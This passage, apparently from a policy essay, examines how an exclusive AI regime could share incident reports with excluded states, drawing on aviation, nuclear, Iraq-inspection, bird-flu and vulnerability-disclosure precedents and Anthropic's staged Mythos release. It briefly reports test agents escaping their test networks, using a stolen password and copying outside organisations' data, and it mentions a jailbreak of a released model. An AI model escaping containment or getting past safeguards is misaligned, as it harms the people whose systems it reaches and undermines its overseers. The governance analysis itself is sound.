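Aviation addresses much of this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has let American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems confidentially since 1976. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration and has no power to punish the people who report. It removes identifying details and publishes a selection of reports in a database that anyone, including foreign governments, can search. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives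 penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

Outsiders may learn more from a confidential system than from an open one, even if it withholds a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that developers would report 20 near misses a year if every report went straight to foreign governments, and 80 if a trusted body received the reports and removed the identifying details. Outsiders would learn more from the confidential system if the body passed on the lessons of more than 20 of the 80 reports. Members that ask for confidentiality would therefore have to show that it brings in enough extra reports to make up for what is withheld.

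Removing names from reports protects anonymity less well in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a reader could often guess which one had the accident. The central body could wait until it has several similar cases and then publish the pattern, or it could accept reports from individual employees as well as companies.

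Aviation's promise of confidentiality also has limits that an AI incident-reporting system should copy. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and publishes its findings. The worry about candour is a good reason to keep the source of a near miss confidential, but once an agent has copied someone's data, neither that worry nor the developer's embarrassment justifies delaying disclosure, because the victim needs to act.

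### How nuclear safety separates its reports

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people there, the state where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries that could be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then the information others need to limit the harm. It must also report what it knows of the cause without waiting for an investigation.

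The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990, rates events from 1 to 7 so that the public can understand how serious they were. Through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), participating countries exchange detailed technical reports on what went wrong in their nuclear power plants. Only participants can read the full reports, but the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which run the system, publish summaries of the lessons.

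Combining the three would make each worse. Engineers may need months to establish a cause, but a neighbour has only hours to decide whether to keep children indoors. A severity rating can be wrong at first. Japan rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only after a month. If the duty to notify had depended on the rating, officials could have argued about the number while the fallout spread. Operators would also probably write less frankly about their own mistakes if journalists could read the technical reports.

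An exclusive AI regime could copy this separation. The convention's most useful rule for excluded states is that warnings go to any country that might suffer harm, whether or not it has reactors. Members of an AI regime could promise to warn any government whose territory an escaped agent had reached, including governments they would never give access to the model.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because Sweden could measure the fallout and expose the Soviet silence, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed that a model had been in their systems. Members also cannot use geography to tell who might be affected, since an agent on the internet can reach any country. To know whom to warn, they would have to log every outside connection during a test and then trace the owners of the systems it reached. Outsiders could ask for an independent check of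 those logs, because they may have no other way to learn that they should have been warned.

Another gap is that the convention lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI regime with the same exception would not require states to report an accident involving a military model, even if the accident struck a civilian hospital abroad.

### Sharing fixes with rivals

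A state may want its rival to have a safety fix, because an accident in the rival state could hurt both of them. The United States was in this position with the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that disables a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code. It protects against thieves and officers who act without orders. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, studies when the United States shared such safety technology and when it held back.

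The US government wanted the Soviet Union to lock its weapons as well. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department official, described the general idea in a public speech but gave no design. The speech revealed little about American warheads, and Soviet engineers were able to develop their own locks.

Sharing the devices themselves proved much harder. In *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), the New York Times reporters Sanger and Broad wrote that the Clinton administration declined to share PALs with China in the 1990s. The Bush administration declined to share them with Pakistan after 2001, although it spent almost $100 million on other help, such as detection equipment. Some officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, while Pakistan suspected that an American device might contain a hidden off switch.

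The law was another obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to help any other state, including Pakistan, make or acquire nuclear weapons. Lawyers could treat a lock as forbidden help because a government that trusts its locks may be readier to deploy its weapons, even though a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. American secrecy law also restricts what officials can tell foreigners about weapon design.

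Ding links the different outcomes partly to the technology. A description can be enough to share a simple safety measure, but a complex one requires engineers to work together, which exposes more secrets and requires more trust. Fixes for AI incidents differ in the same way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists stronger network protections, monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central incident-response team. It also states that safeguards already on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Anthropic likewise concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did.

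The lesson is to keep such monitoring on during tests, even when the safeguards that block the model have to be off. A Chinese laboratory could adopt this practice without seeing any American code, and everyone whose systems its agents might reach would be safer. Handing over the monitoring software would be riskier, because a rival could study it to learn what it misses. The rival might also refuse the software for fear of a backdoor, as Pakistan feared the off switch.

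Most excluded states have no frontier laboratory, so they have little use for better test environments. They need patches for the software they run and help installing them, neither of which reveals how a model works. Members could write an exception for both into the regime's export rules from the start, so that officials don't have to decide during an emergency whether a safety fix counts as proliferation.

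## Giving outsiders a redacted version

An incident report can contain both a warning that a hospital needs and a method of attack that hardly anyone should have. The simplest way to share such a document is to remove the dangerous parts. A redactor marks the passages that would spread a capability, and each recipient gets a version containing only what it can safely know. Producing several versions with different amounts removed is called tiered disclosure.

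Redaction reduces the number of people who can leak the full text. Suppose each government holding it has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 15 holders it is 54%, and with all 193 members of the United Nations a leak is practically certain.

The drawback of redaction is that readers can't tell whether a black bar covers a bomb design or a minister's name. So it matters a lot who writes the full text, who sees it before it is redacted, who redacts it, and who decides which readers get which version.

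### Iraq's weapons declaration

In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Any omission or false statement would be a "material breach" that could lead to war, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. to get uncensored copy of Iraq declaration*. All 15 members of the Council therefore had good reason to read the declaration. The IAEA would check the nuclear part, and UNMOVIC, a UN inspection commission, would check the rest.

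At first the Council agreed to treat its members equally. On 6 December it decided that the inspectors would screen the declaration before any government saw it. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, said every government knew that none of them should see anything the others could not. He promised to tell the Council the criteria for any cuts, according to UN News' *To prevent proliferation, UN experts to review Iraqi Declaration before sharing it* (2002).

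Iraq handed over 11,807 pages on Saturday, along with 352 pages of supplements and some computer disks. About 2,100 pages on the nuclear programme went to the IAEA in Vienna, and the rest reached New York on Sunday evening. The Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report* describes how the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, spent much of that weekend phoning other governments about who would see it. Powell also called officials in Colombia, which held the Council's presidency that month. Late on Sunday, Colombia's ambassador, Alfonso Valdivieso, announced that members with the expertise to assess proliferation risks could have the full text at once. UN officials said that only the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) had that expertise. A Colombian diplomat acknowledged to reporters that this was a "political decision", according to the Pakistani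 newspaper Dawn.

American diplomats sent the declaration to Washington for copying. Britain and France received their copies on Monday, and Russia and China received theirs on Tuesday (Rizvi, 2002, *Security Council Members Fume as they Await Iraq Report*). The US ambassador, John Negroponte, denied claiming a privilege and said the Council was drawing on the expertise of the declared nuclear powers.

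The reason had some merit, because the five could already build nuclear weapons and would have learned little from the declaration about building them. But expertise doesn't fully explain which members got the unedited declaration. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and was due to join the Council in January, yet Valdivieso said that it would get an edited copy like the other new members.

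The elected members were angry. Norway's foreign minister, Jan Petersen, objected to Norway being treated as a "second-class country", and Syria said the arrangement contradicted every kind of logic in the Council, according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said on Monday that he had "no problem" with the decision, but by Wednesday he was calling it "unfortunate".

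The ten elected members received their version on Tuesday 17 December, more than a week after the declaration reached New York. Dawn reported that UNMOVIC gave them about 3,500 pages and the IAEA a separate nuclear report of about 2,000. About 6,300 pages were missing, but the inspectors had not necessarily judged them all dangerous. The IAEA seems to have cut little. Blix had planned to have only the main part, about 3,000 pages, ready by then, according to UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration* (2002). Much of the rest was therefore probably supporting material that nobody had yet edited. One diplomat complained that the gaps seemed to come from the inspectors and the permanent members, not from Iraq.

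Syria sent its copy back on Wednesday. Its deputy ambassador, Fayssal Mekdad, had told reporters, "Either we take a full copy or we don't take anything," according to Dawn. On Thursday the Council met to hear the inspectors' first assessment. Syria's ambassador attended but did not take part, on the ground that Syria could not evaluate a text it had not seen in full (UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier*). The other elected members had had their copies for about 36 hours. Britain's ambassador thought this was the main reason the meeting was so subdued, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war.

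The permanent members were much better prepared. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had approved *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002) the day before, working from the full text. After the meeting, Negroponte told reporters that the declaration's omissions amounted to another material breach. An elected member could not easily check that claim because it could not always tell whether Iraq or the redactors had left something out.

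The editing also delayed the inspectors' own analysis. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, Blix (2002) told the Council that UNMOVIC had received the text a week before the elected members, but that its analysts had spent that week preparing the edited version. Their assessment was therefore only provisional. An AI regime that has one team both redact and analyse documents would have the same problem in an emergency.

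### Why the suppliers' names disappeared

UNMOVIC also removed the names of foreign companies that had knowingly or unknowingly supplied Iraq's weapons programmes, mainly because it needed the companies' help. In the 1990s, UN inspectors had often asked suppliers what they had sold and to whom, and had found front companies by comparing the answers with Iraq's. Blix said that if the inspectors published the names, no foreign supplier would ever talk to them again. The inspectors also worried about liability, since a company might have believed it was selling a fermenter to a brewery (Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*).

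Nonproliferation was another argument for redaction. Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, said that the names and technologies together could give other countries a "road map" for buying the same equipment. The IAEA similarly cut anything that would serve as a shopping list of sensitive equipment or a guide to where to buy it, according to its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*.

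But some governments had a less respectable motive, which was to protect their countries' companies from embarrassment. The Los Angeles Times reported that Council members feared such embarrassment and suspected that Iraq had named prestigious firms on purpose. When reporters asked Blix whether the inspectors would remove the names, he said that was subject to the Council's agreement. Governments whose companies might be on the list therefore had a say in whether anyone else would see the names.

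The names leaked anyway. On 17 December, the day the elected members collected their copies, the Berlin newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* reported that it had obtained part of the unredacted declaration. It counted 150 foreign companies, including 80 German and 24 American ones, according to The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam*. British and French firms were also listed, and two days later the newspaper named Russian and Chinese ones (BBC News' *Russia and China 'broke Iraq embargo'* (2002)). Companies from all five permanent members were therefore named in the unredacted declaration, which those members had read and others had not. Germany, which had the most companies on the list, was about to join the Council and receive a copy without the names.

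Nobody knew who had leaked the list. The Independent thought it could have been Iraq, which had written the declaration and wanted to embarrass the West. Redacting a document doesn't limit what its author can do with the full text. In an AI regime the author would often be a company, which could leak a convenient part of its report while the regime kept the rest secret.

The inspectors' reason for removing the names was probably sincere, but it did not require so much secrecy. They could have replaced each name with a number and a country, which would have protected the companies while telling elected members which countries' firms had equipped Iraq. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, asked the government for the names of British suppliers and the number of suppliers from each country. The government answered that any substantive comment would be premature (Hansard (2002)).

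Excluded states could test a redactor's motives by asking for a harmless substitute for the redacted information. If a member of an AI regime blacks out the name of a data centre for security reasons, it should still be willing to give the country and the month of an accident there. A refusal suggests that security is not its only reason.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The US government had helped fund both teams. They submitted their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

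On 20 December 2011, the US government announced the advice of its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It could not order them to do so. *Science* took the request seriously, but said its response would depend on whether the government had a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them.

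Officials never found a workable way to share the papers only with approved readers. Laboratories in Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt needed to know which mutations to look for in samples from sick people and poultry. Approving many readers would probably lead to a leak, but a short list would leave out laboratories that might see a pandemic strain first. Somebody also had to choose the readers, hold the papers and take responsibility for any leak. American export rules were another obstacle, because they generally exempt published research but may cover a paper that goes only to selected foreigners.

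The countries that had supplied the viruses had a special claim. Fouchier had started with a virus from Indonesia, and Kawaoka had used a gene from a Vietnamese one. Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. In 2007 it had refused to share samples, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) settled that dispute only in May 2011, with a framework that linked virus sharing to a fairer distribution of vaccines and other benefits. In it, they also asked laboratories to share genetic sequence data with whoever had supplied the sample.

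Both viruses were older than the framework, but redaction would still have undermined the bargain behind it. Indonesia would have been expected to keep sending viruses abroad while an American board advised on which results Indonesian scientists could read. If Indonesia had stopped sharing viruses again, every country would have had less warning of a pandemic.

In February 2012 the WHO brought together the researchers, the journals, the funders and the countries that had provided the viruses. They concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system of restricted access, and that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing redacted ones. On 30 March the advisory board reversed its position after reviewing revised papers and new information. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions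 of Fouchier's after further changes. The board judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted an export licence.

Redaction failed with the flu papers for a different reason than with Iraq's declaration. A diplomat could judge much of the declaration without knowing how to build a warhead. But the mutations that a health laboratory could use the papers to look for were the same ones a weapons maker could use them to build, so no editor could remove the danger and keep the benefit.

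Redaction makes some AI documents much less useful to outsiders, but not all. A report that an agent used a stolen password to leave its test network is almost as useful without the password. But suppose a developer finds a training method that lets a small model attack power grids, and outside experts want to check whether the regime's compute limits still work. They would need to know how much compute the method saves and why, which is much of what a rival would want to know.

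### What the draft AI treaty gives each state

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty with unusually detailed rules on information. The treaty would create a coalition open to any state and governed by an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would collect the members' declarations. For example, each member would send it an updated register every 90 days of its larger groups of AI chips, with their locations and serial numbers.

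The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Other provisions limit what reaches it. Inspectors who visit a suspected site must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and reports on interviews with researchers must keep sensitive details confidential as far as possible. The technical body itself would compile the interview reports, and the draft does not explain how keeping details confidential fits with the ban on filtering.

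Other members would get much less, and non-members almost nothing.

| Information | United States and China | Other members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, declarations and inspection results | Everything the technical body has | No general right | No right |
| Tests of AI models | Everything the technical body has | Perhaps a list of tests and a summary of results | No right |
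| Evidence in a dispute | Everything the technical body has | What the Council considers appropriate, if the member raised the dispute | No right |
| The Council's discussions | Full part in them | Relevant sensitive information, if the Council invites the member | No right |
| Proposed amendments | They propose and approve them | The text and the reasons for it, but no vote | No right |
| An attack to stop AI development | Everything the technical body has | A public statement | The same public statement |

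Other members have two firmer rights. Each can send a representative to the division that decides which AI research is off limits, and each can ask another member about a possible violation and must get a clarification within five days. But no article requires the technical body to prepare an edited version of its reports for them, whereas the elected members at least received Iraq's declaration in some form.

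The technical body may give detailed information to members or the public if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This power is useful but insecure, because the United States and China would jointly appoint the director-general and could jointly dismiss them, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA publishes detailed reports despite its own duty of confidentiality, so secrecy and publication can coexist. However, the draft permits such reports without requiring them.

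The imbalance is greatest for states outside the treaty. Members would deny them AI chips, could spy on them and, as a last resort, could sabotage or bomb facilities they believed were being used to develop superintelligence. The attacker would have to state publicly the purpose of the attack, its targets and the conditions for ending it, either at the start or as soon as security allowed. It would not have to publish any evidence, so a non-member could lose a data centre without ever seeing even a redacted version of the grounds for the attack.

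Scher and colleagues give the two countries so much information because neither would trust the other without doing its own analysis. This is a good reason for unfiltered sharing between them, but it doesn't justify denying the other members an edited version. The technical body could prepare one for all members each time it sent a report to Washington and Beijing, and a shorter one for the public. Like UNMOVIC, it would need enough staff to do this without delaying its analysts' work.

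### Testing four safeguards

The first safeguard is to publish the criteria for cuts in advance. The IAEA did this fairly well. It told the Council that it had removed information on weapons technology, on Iraq's attempts to make weapons or sensitive equipment, and on where to buy such equipment, so readers could dispute the list. But the last category was broad enough to hide names that were embarrassing as well as names that would help proliferators. UNMOVIC also wanted to keep the suppliers' cooperation, a reason unrelated to proliferation. An AI regime could allow a few other grounds, such as protecting informants, if it listed them separately. The draft treaty refers repeatedly to "sensitive information" without defining it.

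The board had a clear criterion for redacting the flu papers, which was to remove whatever would let someone repeat the experiments. This was not enough to make redaction work, because health laboratories needed some of the same details.

An independent redactor is hard to arrange. A British minister told parliament that the five permanent members of the Security Council could raise concerns about Iraq's declaration, but that UNMOVIC and the IAEA alone would decide what to cut (Hansard). In practice, the five read the document first and advised on the cuts, and the Council had a say over the suppliers' names. The bird flu board was independent of the researchers, but it was an American body with no members from the countries where people were dying of the virus.

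Most people who can recognise a dangerous passage work for states or companies with something to hide. Nuclear states employ most of the experts on bomb design, and AI companies employ most of the people who would recognise an important training method. A redactor will have to consult these experts, but it could require their advice in writing and recruit some of its own staff from excluded states, under the same secrecy rules as everyone else. The draft treaty's technical body could not act as an independent redactor unless its director-general were protected from dismissal and from vetoes on what the body publishes.

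A log of removals could have helped the elected members understand the 6,300 missing pages. Each entry would give the place and length of a cut, the reason for it, and who asked for it. The United States showed that some of this information was safe to share when it released the declaration's table of contents on 9 December. According to Dawn, the table listed a 30-page section on separating isotopes by laser and a 111-page section on procurement. Readers could see that these sections existed without learning how to separate isotopes. A log for an AI document would need similarly broad headings to avoid giving rivals hints. For the flu papers, the entry "five mutations, two pages" would have shown that something was missing without giving a laboratory anything it could use.

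A log also makes spot checks possible. Suppose an excluded state picks 30 entries at random from a long log, and a small panel with access to the full text checks whether the stated reason for each cut is valid. If one cut in ten is improper, the panel has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one. If only one in fifty is improper, the chance falls to 45%. Spot checks would therefore catch routine hiding of embarrassing material more reliably than a single well-chosen deletion.

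States should be able to appeal such deletions. Syria had no one to appeal to, so it could only accept the edited copy or send it back. The flu researchers got a second hearing that changed the outcome, but it took more than three months from the board's first announcement. Indonesia and Vietnam took part in the WHO's meeting but had no formal right to challenge the board's advice. The draft treaty lets members take complaints to the Executive Council, where either the United States or China could block a remedy, and it gives non-members no appeal.

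An appeal also has to be quick enough to matter. The elected members received Iraq's declaration two days before the Council met to discuss it, so even a two-week appeal would have come too late. The panel would have to rule within hours on warnings about a live AI incident. If members cite a document to justify sanctions or an attack, the regime could instead forbid them to act until the panel has ruled, except in an emergency. Members would be tempted to call every case an emergency, so the panel should review each use of the exception afterwards and publish its finding.

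## Releasing information in stages or after a delay

The scientists and officials who met to discuss the bird flu papers preferred to publish them in full after a delay rather than release redacted versions immediately. A delay avoids the need to separate useful details from dangerous ones. Members can make everyone wait equally, or they can use staged release, giving some recipients information or access before others. Excluded states are usually last to receive either, so they need to know whether the wait protects them too or only the members.

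### When waiting helps

Disclosing information often becomes less dangerous over time, because defenders fix weaknesses and other people discover the same thing. Meanwhile, the harm to outsiders from not knowing grows, since they can't guard against a danger they haven't heard of. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger of disclosure by more than the harm outsiders suffer from not knowing during that month.

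Suppose a vendor has just issued a patch for a software flaw without explaining what it repairs. If someone published the details today, attackers could do $1 billion of damage in a certain country, and the damage falls in proportion as systems there install the patch. A few attackers have already found the flaw themselves. Each month of silence costs the country $100 million, because owners who would have disconnected their machines don't know that they should. (The number of targets shrinks each month but more attackers learn of the flaw, so assume that this cost stays level.) If 40% of the remaining unpatched systems install the patch each month, publishing after t months costs, in millions of dollars:

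1,000 × 0.6ᵗ + 100t

The table compares this country with another that has as much to lose but where only 10% of the remaining systems install the patch each month.

| Months of delay | Unpatched, fast country | Total cost, fast country | Unpatched, slow country | Total cost, slow country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1,000 million | 100% | $1,000 million |
| 1 | 60% | $700 million | 90% | $1,000 million |
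| 2 | 36% | $560 million | 81% | $1,010 million |
| 3 | 22% | $516 million | 73% | $1,029 million |
| 4 | 13% | $530 million | 66% | $1,056 million |
| 6 | 5% | $647 million | 53% | $1,131 million |

Three months is the best delay for the fast country. A fourth month would reduce the hazard by only $86 million, which is less than the extra delay would cost. The slow country gains nothing from the first month of delay and loses a little more with each month after that. If its systems installed the patch as quickly as the fast country's, a three-month delay would cost it half as much. Members that choose a release date based on their own systems may therefore believe they are being prudent for everyone while protecting only themselves.

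There is no patch for knowledge of how to train a dangerous model. This knowledge becomes less hazardous mainly because other developers work it out, which means that *a* rises over time in the marginal-hazard test.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software engineers have decades of experience with planned delay. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, described their usual practice to a US Senate committee. Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle newly found flaws. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure has five steps:

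1. A researcher finds a flaw.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes and tests a repair, and the parties plan when to publish.
5. They publish the flaw together with the repair.

The process ends only when users have widely installed the repair.

Researchers typically give the vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which keeps the vendor from ignoring the report indefinitely. The deadline can also backfire. In 2015 Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha", according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

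Deadlines are getting shorter because of AI. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the 90-day deadline for flaws the company reports before the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, the company will aim for 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A vendor making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

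Manion considered the process largely solved for one researcher and one vendor, but it is much harder when dozens of companies have to fix the same flaw.

### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of computer processors that let one program read another's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. They were especially serious for cloud services, where many customers share a machine. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported them to the chip companies in June 2017.

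The normal 90-day deadline would have fallen around the end of August. But the repairs required chip makers, operating-system companies and cloud providers to work together, so Google extended the deadline to 9 January 2018, according to Intel's letter to Congress (2018). The new date was more than seven months after the chip designer Arm learned of the flaws.

The companies first told those who could help with the repair. Within 10 days, Arm told customers that design their own chips, but it told the rest only in January, according to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018). Intel told certain computer makers and cloud providers once it had fixes for them to test. Microsoft, Amazon, and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba all knew in advance, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*.

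The US Department of Homeland Security, its emergency response team US-CERT, and CERT/CC found out only when the news broke on 3 January, six days early. A White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) hadn't known either. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before the official date.

China's government may well have known for months. A former NSA employee told reporters it was a "near certainty" that Beijing had followed Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners. Alibaba said the idea that it might have shared the information was baseless, and researchers found no evidence of misuse. If the suspicion is right, a government had almost no chance of an early warning unless its country had a large computer maker or cloud provider.

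Intel defended the secrecy by arguing that telling operators of critical infrastructure would not have sped up repairs and would have made a leak more likely. But a government needs time to understand a flaw before it can advise anyone, even if a power company can't rewrite the code inside a processor. US-CERT's first guidance linked to an advisory stating that only replacing the chip would fully remove the problem, and the agency later told users to install patches instead. The European Union's response team published its advice on 8 January (CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2018-001* (2018)). Smaller cloud companies were still struggling weeks later. Bryan Cantrill, the technology chief of one of them, Joyent, said that "other folks had a six-month head start."

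Experience also suggests that the risk of leaks was smaller than Intel feared. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told in confidence, and of none by the US government's response teams. Manion told the senators that the delay in telling the government was "probably too long" (Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018)). Arm apparently came to agree, because it briefed the Department of Homeland Security before a later variant was published.

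A head start of a few days would not have been enough. Microsoft had a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice of such flaws, but this news leaked six days early, before that notice was due. Vendors also had an unsolved fairness problem, because if they tell Washington, they have to explain why they didn't tell everyone else.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic used staged release for a whole model. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gives access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical systems, so that they can repair their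 software before others build a similar model.

Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic described these three cases only after the maintainers had patched the flaws.

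The first stage of the Mythos release failed to keep out unauthorised users and favoured the American government. Members of a private online forum gained access without permission on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Anthropic had briefed American agencies beforehand, and the NSA received access. In late April the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 organisations. It cited the danger of misuse, but also a worry unrelated to proliferation, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without degrading the government's own access.

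At first the partners had to keep their findings confidential, a condition Anthropic said the partners had requested. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. In May Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with other companies, governments, journalists and the public if they followed responsible disclosure practices (Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*).

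By the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. It had also found that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

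### The European talks and the June directive

The EU spent much of the spring seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for information and access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

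After a meeting on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, but the EU first had to set up suitable safeguards, and ENISA could not yet use the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The two sides were still negotiating the terms of "secure access" when the US government intervened.

By then Anthropic had two newer models. Mythos 5 was the successor to the preview, and Fable 5 was a version for the public with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

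The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview, and some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing kept using it. Techzine reported that Anthropic told the EU agency ENISA that access was no longer possible, so the EU apparently lost its place before it had used the model.

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026)). The partners were more than 100 American companies and government agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, and Anthropic began working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*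 (2026). In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

### What excluded governments learned

A developer can tell a government about a model without letting it use the model. Any government could read Anthropic's announcement, its report on the model's tests, and the details of flaws that maintainers had repaired. The Commission learned somewhat more from several meetings about what Mythos could do, what that meant for European cybersecurity, and the plans for Project Glasswing, but it made limited progress in getting details of the flaws (ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*).

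Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, on what Mythos had found in the financial system's software. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Governments without such access probably had only the public documents. The change of terms in May allowed but did not require partners to warn these governments.

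Anthropic was right not to hand out lists of unrepaired flaws, but a ministry could have used a schedule showing which kinds of software would need urgent updates and roughly when.

The June directive came with even less explanation. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It believed the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Foreign governments could hardly evaluate a reason that the developer itself had to guess.

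Reports later gave two reasons for the order. Amazon and other companies had warned officials about jailbreaks, and officials were worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 (Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). If officials had good evidence that the group had access, they should have told other governments immediately, because a hostile group might have been able to use the model against any of them. Instead, foreign defenders lost access to the model and were not officially told that an attacker might have it.

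### How much of a secret Mythos was

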